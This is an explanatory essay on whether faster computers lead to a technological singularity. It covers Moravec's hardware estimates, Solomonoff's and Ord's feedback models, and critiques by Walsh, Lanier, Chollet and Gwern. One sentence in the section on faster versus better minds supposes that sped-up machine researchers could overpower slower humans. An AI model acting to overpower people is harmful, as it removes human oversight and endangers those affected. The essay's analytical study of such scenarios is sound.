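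## How did computing speed become part of the singularity argument?

Neither von Neumann's complexity threshold nor Good's intelligence explosion required computers to keep getting faster. Later writers brought speed into the argument in two ways. Some argued that a mind like ours could run on a computer once the computer performed as many operations a second as a brain, which suggests a date for human-level machines. Others described a feedback loop in which machines do computer research and use each gain in speed to reach the next one sooner. Of the two arguments, only the feedback loop leads from human-level machines to a singularity.

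### Enough power to match a brain

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls working on computer vision in the early 1970s and soon finding his laboratory's mainframe far too slow for the job. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated that AI needed about a million times more computing power than it had. He compared the problem to flight. With a weak engine, an aircraft has to be almost perfectly designed, but with enough power even a shingle will fly, and engineers can refine the shape later.

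*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is a reply preserved among McCarthy's computer files and presumably written by McCarthy himself. It expresses doubt that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more computing power. It also proposes a test. By Moravec's own figures, an existing computer could fully process a large picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. If computer vision lacked only speed, someone should be able to demonstrate a program that saw as well as a person but took that long to process each picture.

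Moravec's better argument was that faster machines would help research. Someone who waits two days for each result can test very few ideas, while a faster machine would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment and improve them. Speed would then help people find the missing ideas, but it would not replace those ideas. The commentator partly agreed, conceding that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

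Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the power needed from the retina:

- The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 trillion.

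Moravec checked this estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 trillion instructions a second to do the same, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But Moravec had no independent measure of that efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the check gives his estimate little support.

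Moravec also blamed slow hardware for AI's slow progress. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, computers became far cheaper, but most AI programs still ran at about a million instructions a second because budgets per researcher shrank. After 1990, the power available doubled every year, and machines began to read text and recognize speech. The economist Robin Hanson objected, in a comment printed with the essay, that progress had followed speed in fields such as chess and speech recognition, but many researchers had avoided those fields because speed limited them, and had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and a vast store of accumulated knowledge.

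### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's dates

Vinge used the word "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in 1983. In his 1993 essay, he based a forecast on the steady improvement of hardware, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said the first three depended on better hardware. In a note to a reprint, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he added that the biological route also depended on it, indirectly.

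Vinge argued that progress would speed up greatly once superhuman intelligence was driving it, partly because that intelligence would create still greater intelligence in still less time. He compared this with the advance humans made over natural selection, since people can run through possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test them in the real world. Machines would run such simulations faster still. He did not think hardware alone was enough, and he expected many false starts in developing the software. He therefore expected machines to become self-aware only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

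Kurzweil (2001) generalized the hardware trend into a "law of accelerating returns", under which technological change is exponential and the rate of exponential growth itself increases. He concluded that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Faster hardware mattered more to his argument than to Vinge's, because he used it as the main evidence for the law and to date his predictions. But he also said a machine would need the right software, which he expected researchers to obtain largely by studying the brain.

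Both Moravec and Kurzweil gave dates that can now be checked. The table uses the GeForce RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, or roughly $900 at 1999 prices.

| Forecast | Operations a second | Cost of machine | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10 trillion | $10 million | before 2010 | reached in 2004, for about $6 million |
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 trillion | $1,000 | before 2030 | card performs 82.5 trillion |
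| Kurzweil, 1999 | 20,000 trillion | $1,000 | 2019 | card about 240 times too slow |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10,000 trillion | $1,000 | about 2020 | card about 120 times too slow |

Moravec's hardware forecasts did well. Grace (2015) found that computing then cost about $3 for a billion arithmetic operations a second, against about $1 on the curve Moravec had drawn in 1997. Kurzweil's forecasts did badly, mainly because he set a target 100 to 200 times higher than Moravec's for nearly the same date. The comparison leaves out the cost of the computer around the card, which makes both men's forecasts look more accurate. Counting the coarse 8-bit operations that many AI programs use would help the forecasts a little, since the card performs about eight times as many of them per second, but that is still far short of Kurzweil's figures.

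In his first forecast, Moravec equated the power of a human brain with 10 trillion operations a second. In 2004, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that exceeded that speed, but nobody ran anything like a human mind on it. By then Moravec had raised his estimate tenfold, by scaling up from the retina by volume rather than by number of neurons. Hal Finney, a programmer, complained in 1999 that Moravec now expected human-level machines by 2040, ten to thirty years later than in his 1988 book. The complaint is a little unfair, because the 1988 dates were for hardware.

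### Solomonoff's "infinity point"

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) describes the feedback loop. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years if the number of computer scientists stays the same. If artificial computer scientists double that number, the next doubling of computing power per dollar takes two years. The same money then buys more artificial scientists, who make computing cheaper still.

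He expressed this in two equations. The size of the community is *c*, which starts at 1, the amount of computing a dollar buys is *x*, and *R* is the rate of spending on artificial scientists:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

In the first equation, each year's spending adds more scientists as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of scientists. Solomonoff set *A* to 0.1733 so that *x* would double every four years if *c* stayed at 1.

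For any positive rate of spending, *c* becomes infinite in a finite time. If each year's spending is enough to buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price, this happens in about 4.6 years. With a hundredth of that spending, it takes about 21.5 years, less than five times as long.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion then and about $100 million forty years later. Spending another $10 million a year would lead to the "infinity point" 11 years after that, in about 2036. He thought it very likely that the computer science community's capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, but he did not expect a literal infinity, which in science usually means that the equations have broken down.

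In Solomonoff's account, the loop needed more than cheap computing. It could start only with a machine that solved problems about as well as a person, and he thought researchers needed a general theory of problem solving before they could build one. He called this the most critical bottleneck and estimated that it could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years. His artificial scientists did not have to think faster than people, because his equations count only how much research capacity there is.

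Later writers usually tell a simpler version. Artificial researchers run on the hardware they improve, and doubling its speed always takes them two years of their own working time. The first doubling therefore takes two calendar years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Each doubling takes half the time left before the end of the fourth year, so the total never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. Under Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power that the industry kept up for decades, the total time has no such limit if human researchers always need two years for each step.

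| Doublings | Speed | Time at a steady pace | Time if researchers speed up too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 times | 4 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 8 times | 6 years | 3.5 years |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 20 years | 4 years, less 34 hours |
| 20 | about a million times | 40 years | 4 years, less 2 minutes |

Steady doubling is only exponential growth, while with the feedback loop the speed exceeds every finite number before the end of the fourth year.

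Eliezer Yudkowsky made the boldest claim for speed in a mailing-list argument in November 1996. Hanson had suggested that each improvement in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to make it. Yudkowsky replied that greater intelligence was unnecessary and that "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". Hanson (1996) objected that computer power does not equal smartness. Another participant answered that it did not have to, because the scenario began with machines already as intelligent as people, which would then need only more speed.

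That answer deals with only half of Hanson's objection. Infinite speed might be enough to finish any finite task, but reaching it requires repeatedly doubling the speed of computers, and each doubling may be harder than the last. Suppose each takes 50 percent more work than the one before. The doublings then take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, and the singularity arrives after eight years instead of four. If the work doubles each time, every step takes two years, as in Moore's law. If it triples, the steps take 2, 3, 4.5 years and so on, and progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster. Speed is therefore sufficient only if the work grows by less than a factor of two at each step, and Yudkowsky had assumed that it does not grow at all.

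### What it takes to reach infinity

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, asked how strong the feedback between knowledge and computing speed must be to produce a singularity. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed then grows exponentially. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, there is a singularity. To his surprise, there was still a singularity when he assumed that speed grew only as the square of knowledge, but not when speed was simply proportional to knowledge.

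Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, examined the border between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Suppose a quantity *x* starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to *x* raised to some power. If the power is 2, *x* becomes infinite at time 1. If it is 1.1, *x* becomes infinite at time 10, and if it is 1.01, at time 100. If the power is exactly 1, growth is exponential. A slightly faster growth rate, *x*(1 + log *x*), gives double exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, but *x* is still finite at every time.

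Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, as well as losses from coordinating ever more computers and people (quoted in Hanson 1999). Moravec found the border to be narrow, so even small losses might determine which side of it a real process falls on.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that such equations treat improvement as continuous, although each round of designing and building a better machine takes time. Suppose a machine's ability, *A*, starts at 1 and grows by *A*² per year. If the growth is continuous, *A* becomes infinite after one year. If the growth comes in rounds that each take a year, the yearly values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is very fast, but *A* never becomes infinite, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a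 finite amount.

Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and proves that a singularity in this kind of model requires exactly two conditions. The generation times must have a finite sum, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. The gains must also add up without limit.

| Generation times, in years | Gains | Total time | Total gain | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
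| 2, 1, ½, ¼, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 4 years | unlimited | yes, at 4 years |
| 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … | 1, 2, 4, 8, … | unlimited | unlimited | no |
| 2, 1, ½, ¼, … | 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, … | 4 years | at most 2 | no |

The middle row has no singularity, even though its generation times also shrink toward zero. The terms ⅓ and ¼ add up to more than a half, as do the next four terms and the eight after that, so the total time slowly passes every limit. After ten years the machine has completed more than 12,000 rounds, and its total gain has more than 3,700 digits. In the top row, by contrast, the gains never increase, and shorter rounds alone produce the singularity.

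A process can therefore transform the world without reaching a mathematical singularity. Ord notes that Kurzweil himself thought double exponential growth was more plausible than a true singularity, because he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

### What stops a real process

The four-year series soon becomes physically absurd. Its 30th doubling takes about an eighth of a second, and its 50th about a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels about 34 meters. In that time the researchers would have to design a computer, manufacture it and move themselves onto it.

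Ord thinks a minimum generation time is a particularly likely obstacle. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, training a better model may take months, and replacing the machines that print chips may take decades. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably stop producing gains unless the slower parts improved too. If no doubling in the four-year series can take less than a month, the first five doublings still go as planned and take just under four years. Speed then doubles every month, or about 4,000-fold a year, which is extremely fast but only exponential.

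Growth may also reach a limit. Ord lists the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data, any of which might stop the process long before it reached the limits of intelligence itself. Expanding into space would not sustain a singularity, because a civilization can spread no faster than light, so the amount of matter it can reach grows at most with the cube of time.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, also expects the laws of physics to rule out a strict singularity. But he points out that today's computers are extremely far from the physical limits. Turning much of the Earth into the best possible computers would change the world beyond recognition, even though every quantity stayed finite.

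Some infinities depend only on the choice of scale. Hutter imagines a chess program that approaches perfect play, which he scores as 1. If he measures it by 1/(1 − score), the result goes to infinity as the program becomes perfect, even though its play does not improve in any extraordinary way. Ord's example is the average time between a machine's mistakes, which becomes infinite when the machine stops making any. Neither machine needs any ability outside its own set of tasks.

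### Faster minds or better minds

Chalmers distinguished speed explosions from intelligence explosions in a 2010 paper that Hutter calls the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal. The four-year series is a speed explosion. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion needs a proportionality assumption, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it holds, a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designers can design a successor that is more intelligent than itself by a similar proportion.

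A speed explosion instead assumes that the work needed for each doubling of speed does not grow too quickly. Either assumption could be true without the other. Chalmers also considered both explosions together, with each generation twice as fast as the last and 10 percent more intelligent. If every generation took two years, intelligence would take about 15 years to double. If the first generation took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, because its designers were twice as fast, intelligence would pass every finite level within four years, provided that the gains never ran out.

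Hutter imagined a virtual society of intelligent programs and asked what a speed explosion would look like from inside and outside it. If the computers sped up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants would notice nothing unless they could see the outside world, which would seem to slow down. With fast enough acceleration, they could live through an endless future in a finite period of outside time. People outside would see the society speed up. For a while they could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind, and eventually the activity might look like random noise. Neither group would necessarily observe an intelligence explosion.

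The result changes if only the inhabitants speed up. They have more time to think about each thing they observe, which should improve their decisions, but they receive less new information for every hour of thought. If only the surroundings speed up, the inhabitants are better informed but have less time to reason. Hutter suspected that both kinds of improvement have limits. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, for example, a player who already knew a perfect strategy would not play any better by thinking faster.

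In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that a superhuman mind could take:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

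Yudkowsky's loop leads to speed superintelligence, Solomonoff's growing community is closest to collective superintelligence, and Good's ultraintelligent machine is a quality superintelligence. Vinge had made a similar distinction in 1993. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weak superhumanity" and thought that many speculations about superintelligence were only about this. He expected "strong superhumanity" to be profoundly different, which he illustrated with the example of the fast dog.

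The distinction matters because a pure speed explosion makes minds faster but otherwise leaves them unchanged. Human-level researchers running a million times faster could soon make every discovery that people would eventually make by thought alone, which might be enough to transform science or overpower the slower humans who made them. But problems that human-level minds could never solve would remain unsolved, and a one-day experiment would seem to these researchers to last almost 3,000 years.

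Hutter concluded that it is hard to draw a sharp boundary between speed and intelligence. Many AI programs make better decisions when they can do more computing. Some of these programs eventually reach the best possible answer on simple, well-defined problems, but on more realistic problems, usually ones that involve learning, they stop improving before that point, however much computing power they have.

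## Why might a faster machine be no more capable?

Critics of the singularity rarely deny that computers have become far faster, but they dispute, for quite different reasons, what follows from that. They often cite Vinge's example of a dog whose mind runs much faster than normal.

### The fast dog

Vinge imagined a thousand years of dog life. A dog's mind running at a million times normal speed would live through them in just under nine hours, but hardly anyone would expect it to have learned algebra by the end.

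Vinge did not mean his example of a faster-thinking dog as an argument against a singularity, but the AI researcher Toby Walsh used it against the people Vinge had inspired. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Walsh writes that such a dog is still unlikely to play chess. He also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Pinker's remark follows a list of inventions that never arrived, such as domed cities and commuting by jet-pack. The list shows that people can imagine things that never happen, but it has little to do with speed.

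A better reason, which Walsh gives, is that human intelligence depends on many years of experience and training, and it is far from clear that a higher clock speed could replace them. He accepts that hardware has let AI systems learn sooner and from more data. He also expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially.

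The example is persuasive because speeding up the dog's brain adds no memory, no language and no new way of learning. Vinge thought people would eventually have the same trouble. He wrote that a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would look more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person.

Unlike a dog, some programs can rewrite their own methods. Suppose a programmer supplies a way of checking answers, and the program tries every method that fits into 40 binary digits and keeps the best. A machine that tests a million methods a second needs almost 13 days to try all 1.1 trillion or so, and a machine a thousand times faster needs about 18 minutes. Either machine may finish with a method that neither it nor the programmer had before, and can use that method from then on. If the deadline is one day, only the faster machine is sure to find the best method.

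Blind search does not get far, however. Each additional binary digit doubles the number of candidates, so trying every method of 100 digits would take about 40 trillion years at a billion tests a second. A practical system needs a learning procedure to tell it which candidates are promising. Extra speed helps such a system because it can search, learn and test. The dog can learn a little, but it cannot redesign how it learns.

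This reply would not satisfy Walsh, who argues that believers in a singularity confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at doing it. By 2016 deep learning had greatly improved speech and image recognition, but a network that recognized speech better did not improve deep learning itself. People had improved it, with considerable effort. People also find it much easier to learn a new task than to become better at learning in general. For example, average performance on IQ tests has risen over the past century, but only slowly.

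Walsh's distinction is a good one, and a speech recognizer is like the dog, because running it faster only produces the same transcripts sooner. But the distinction matters less for a system that writes and improves programs, because skill at that task is also skill at improving methods. Walsh was describing the systems of his time, and he gives no reason why a later system could not work on learning algorithms.

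### The missing software

Much like the dog, a computer without the right program would not become more capable just by running faster. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought that believers in a singularity had never explained where the program would come from. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he called it the "Great Shame of computer science" that software hardly improved as computers got faster.

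Lanier compared his new laptop with a computer he had used ten years earlier, which took about an hour to index his files for searching. The new laptop was far faster in every respect, but it needed all night to index his files. Lanier says that computers double in speed every year and a half or so, which makes them about a hundred times faster after ten years. If the new laptop was a hundred times faster and took eight hours, it had 800 times as much work to do.

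Lanier gave several reasons why a faster machine might be no more capable. Organizing twice as much data usually takes more than twice the work. Disks had also grown faster than the connections that read them, so the connections held up the rest of the machine. Large programs contain old code written for other circumstances, and programmers spend much of their effort making the pieces fit together. He also partly blamed faster hardware itself, because programmers rushed out new versions to take advantage of it and left their successors to fix the problems.

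Lanier did not expect software to escape these problems by rewriting itself. Some of his colleagues imagined that a neural network might grow large and fast enough to have a moment of insight and replace its own operating system. Lanier answered that in every example he knew, things that could change quickly could change only a little. He gave the example of germs, which adapt quickly to new drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

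Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, thought Lanier was romanticizing old computers and invited him to try doing some real work on a fifteen-year-old machine. He explained that programs still felt slow because users kept asking them to do more. He gave speech recognition as an example of progress. Between 1985 and 2001, the price of a program fell from $5,000 to $50, its vocabulary grew from 1,000 words to 100,000, and the training it needed fell from three hours to five minutes. The 2001 program could also follow continuous speech, which the 1985 one could not.

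This shows that computers had become more useful, but not why. The newer program ran on much faster hardware, so the improvement could have come from better software, greater speed, or both. Kurzweil's reply to the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos has the same problem. Dertouzos had written that faster chips would not necessarily get smarter. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil replied that he had recently talked with a German speaker through a machine that translated both sides of the conversation.

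Kurzweil also argued that software improves exponentially, as hardware does, citing his estimate that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. He estimated that processors doubled in performance for their price about every year. At these rates, over thirty years programmers would become 32 times as productive, and processors would deliver about a billion times the performance for their price. The gap that bothered Lanier therefore widens every year by Kurzweil's figures.

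He agreed that sufficient hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and his main answer was to get the software by studying the brain. He expected detailed models of its several hundred regions within thirty years. Lloyd Watts had already modeled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing, and a speech recognizer that used these models could pick out one speaker against background noise.

Kurzweil added that the brain's design must be simpler than its wiring suggests. He estimated that the human genome contains only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word took up at the time. That is too little to list the brain's 100 trillion connections. The genome instead specifies processes that wire the brain partly at random, and experience then organizes the result.

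Ten years later Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves challenged this plan in the essay "The Singularity Isn't Near". They argued that running existing software faster would not be enough, and that better software required a scientific understanding of human cognition. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they reasoned that the software could come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building an equivalent from scratch, and that an adequate understanding was unlikely by 2045.

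Allen and Greaves called the obstacle a "complexity brake". The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more". If so, faster computers might help scientists collect data on the brain without bringing them much closer to a theory of it.

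Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book whose title he borrowed. Kurzweil's earlier argument about the genome is a more useful answer to the complexity brake. If a fairly small set of instructions produces the brain, theories of the brain need not keep getting more complicated. But a short description can still be very hard to understand. Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton needed a constructor to read its description. A genome likewise needs a cell to read it, followed by years of growth and experience, to produce a brain that can think.

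Engineers developed the most capable AI software without first completing either side's program of brain research or von Neumann's theory of automata. The neural networks they trained drew very little on detailed models of the brain's regions. Allen and Greaves were right that running the programs of 2011 faster would not have made them generally capable, but they were probably wrong that better programs required a prior understanding of human thought. Training uses computation to produce software, so faster machines helped produce the software that they and Lanier said speed could not replace.

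### Problems that grow faster than computers

Some problems stay out of reach even with good software, because the work grows so fast with the size of the problem. Suppose someone has *n* weights and wants to know whether some of them add up to exactly one ton. The obvious method is to try every selection. Each weight is either in or out, so there are 2ⁿ selections, and adding one weight doubles the work. By contrast, comparing every item in a list with every other takes only about *n*² steps, so adding one item to a long list increases the work only slightly.

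The table shows the largest problem a computer can finish in an hour at a billion steps a second, and at a million times that speed. The last row uses *n*!, the number of orders in which a traveler can visit *n* places, which equals 1 × 2 × 3 × … × *n*.

| Steps needed | Largest *n* in an hour | Largest *n*, a million times faster | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n*² | 1.9 million | 1.9 billion | 1,000 times |
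| *n*³ | about 15,300 | about 1.5 million | 100 times |
| 2*ⁿ* | 41 | 61 | 20 more |
| *n*! | 15 | 20 | 5 more |

Each extra weight doubles the work, and 20 doublings multiply it by about a million, so a millionfold speed-up lets the computer handle only 20 more weights in the same time. A second millionfold speed-up would add another 20. If computers doubled in speed every year and a half, they could handle one more weight every year and a half. Faster computers would help even less with the traveler's problem, because going from 20 places to 21 multiplies the work by 21, and going from 21 to 22 multiplies it by 22. Walsh concludes that even exponential improvement is not enough to overcome such problems.

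There are problems that no computer can solve, however fast it is. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write another program, D, that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

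The proof does not depend on how fast H runs. A faster machine can follow a program for more steps, and so find more of the programs that stop. But running for a trillion steps does not by itself show that a program will never stop. The same limit applies to people, unless human brains can do something that no computer can. The limit is therefore no reason to think that a machine could not far surpass people.

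In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern accepts all these theorems but denies that we can learn much from them about what an AI system could achieve. The figures in the table are for a method that finds an exact answer by trying every possibility. A delivery company that needs a good route between real towns can use a cleverer method or accept a route slightly longer than the shortest one.

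Even the faster computer in the table could plan a route with only 20 stops if it tried every order. Gwern reports that researchers have solved a routing problem with 85,900 stops, although the number of possible orders has about 386,500 digits. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length.

A program can also get around a hard problem by making random choices and accepting a small chance of error, or by exploiting special features of the data it will actually receive. People can change the problem, too. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way, but it does not need to be better if someone puts lines or barcodes on the floor.

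Gwern was answering the writer Ramez Naam, among others. Naam pointed out that chemists still struggle to simulate molecules, although a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s. He thought that designing minds might be similar. If the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence wanted, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only √2 (about 1.41) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70 percent as intelligent as itself. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty grows almost in proportion to the intelligence.

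Gwern finds this model hard to understand, because the AI could copy itself to produce a successor 100 percent as intelligent. In Naam's calculation, the designer also has a fixed amount of computing power, but a capable machine might obtain more. Chemists get useful results from approximations and rarely insist on exact answers.

Gwern also objects that a small advantage can have large effects. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, against a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. By the standard formula, Komodo would score about 94 percent against him. If no games were drawn, it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. A small advantage also has a large effect in any long task that a single blunder can ruin. An agent with a 2 percent chance of a blunder at each step completes 100 steps only 13 percent of the time. Halving that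 chance raises its success rate to 37 percent.

Gwern's reply succeeds against the claim that complexity keeps all machines close to the human level, but it gives less support to the claim that speed is what matters. Computers got from 20 stops to 85,900 because people invented better methods, as with sorting, and not because the machines ran faster. Gwern's points about specialized chips and additional hardware do support speed, since an agent with a thousand times the computing power can solve larger problems and avoid more mistakes. How much larger depends on the problem, as the table shows.

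### Minds and their surroundings

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued that it was a mistake to look for intelligence only inside the machine. He described a brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He asked readers to imagine a newly created human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, and doubted that it would survive for more than a few days.

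Chollet also observed that most people with extremely high IQs do not achieve anything extraordinary. He took this as a sign that people's surroundings limit them more than their brains do. If he is right, a faster brain in the same surroundings may achieve little more.

Chollet supported his view with a mathematical result called the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a program has seen the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to guess the next one. Of all the possible sequences of 0s and 1s that begin this way, half continue with 0 and half with 1, so averaged over all of them, guessing 0, as most people would, is no better than a coin toss. He concluded that a system can be intelligent only with respect to particular kinds of problems.

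In a reply published the following month, Yudkowsky objected that the theorem averages over every possible world, and that nearly all of these are random noise. The actual world is full of patterns, and a mind that is good at finding them in one place is often good at finding them elsewhere. Human brains evolved to deal with problems quite unlike space travel, yet people, unlike chimpanzees, have worked out how to reach the Moon. Yudkowsky also thought that the differences among people were tiny compared with the difference between people and chimpanzees, so the careers of very clever people were weak evidence of what a mind far outside the human range could do.

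The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is a good defense of general intelligence but a poor argument for speed. A chimpanzee's neurons work at about the same pace as a person's, but the human brain is about three times as large and is organized somewhat differently. This suggests that size and organization can matter a great deal even when speed hardly differs.

Speed helps when the environment can run faster too. In October 2017, the AI company DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, which would take a person about 560 years at one game an hour without sleep. It then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Fast computation gave the program the experience that Walsh said a faster clock could not replace.

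But Go has exact rules, and a computer can play out a game as fast as it can calculate the moves. A program learning to treat a chronic disease must wait to see whether a treatment works, however fast it runs, unless someone has built a simulation good enough to learn from. Chollet's argument is still strong in fields that lack such a simulation.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He thought that skill alone was a poor guide, because a developer can buy almost any level of it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Leaving out several weights, his formula comes to this:

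intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalizing ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

"Difficulty of generalizing" means how much the situations a system must handle differ from those it has practiced on. Prior knowledge is what the system already knew that helps with the task, and experience is the information it takes in while learning. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new game, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million. The first is far more intelligent by this definition.

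Chollet's formula for intelligence does not include speed, so a machine that takes 1,000 days to play its ten million games is as intelligent by this measure as one that plays the same games in a day. Chollet mentioned that someone with practical aims might also want to measure efficiency in time, energy or computation, but his main definition measures efficiency only in terms of information.

A faster machine can still do better by Chollet's measure. Given three examples of an unfamiliar puzzle, a slow machine may have time to test a thousand rules against them, while a fast one may have time to test a billion. The fast machine is more likely to find the right rule without seeing a fourth example. It has used computation in place of experience, which raises its score under Chollet's formula. Chollet published a set of such puzzles with his definition, and later scores on them have depended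 partly on how much computation the solver used.

Chollet's definition may not matter to an employer if a machine does its job well, whether it learned from ten examples or ten million. Chollet would reply that the machine may fail as soon as the job changes, and machines often do. But if the machine can practice the changed job fast enough, the employer may hardly notice the interruption.

### More than one kind of ability

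Chollet's formula still produces a single number once someone has chosen the tasks. Other critics doubt that any one number can represent intelligence. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft whom Gwern quotes, called intelligence a "huge constellation of tasks of widely differing complexity". He expected computers to take over more and more of these tasks but leave plenty for people.

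The table of growth rates lends this some support. After a millionfold speed-up, a computer can compare every pair of items in a list a thousand times as long, choose from 20 more weights, and plan a route through five more places. It still cannot determine, for every program, whether that program will stop. No single factor measures how much more capable the computer has become, because the gain depends on the task.

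Even performance on a single task can be measured in several ways. Walsh points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. He assumes that some reasonable scale exists, without settling which one is right.

Counting neurons does not provide a scale of intelligence either. By Gwern's figures, a fly has about 250,000 neurons and a mouse about 71 million, but it would be odd to call the mouse 284 times as intelligent. People have 86 billion neurons, and elephants have about three times as many. Gwern suspects that much of the elephant's brain controls its enormous body.

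Lanier doubted that people would recognize a more intelligent species if they met one. He wrote that anyone who thinks it would be obvious should visit a dog show, or a gathering of people who believe aliens have abducted them. Gwern also thinks people judge other minds badly, but concludes that a program's progress may take everyone by surprise. To most observers, everything below the human level looks equally bad, so they do not notice a program improving until it is nearly as good as they are. It may then pass the best human players within a few years.

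Still, we can often say that one machine is more capable than another without measuring both on a common scale. If two computers have the same program and memory, the faster one can solve every problem that the slower one can solve before a deadline, and often others. We can call it more capable without scoring the extra problems, just as we can say that a person who speaks French and German knows more languages than a person who speaks only French.

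If one machine is better at proving theorems and another at driving, neither is more capable overall unless someone decides which task matters more. A faster calculator is more capable than a slower one, but neither can be ranked against a dog, which cannot multiply but can find its way home. Being faster therefore does not put a machine closer to humans on a scale that runs from dogs to people.

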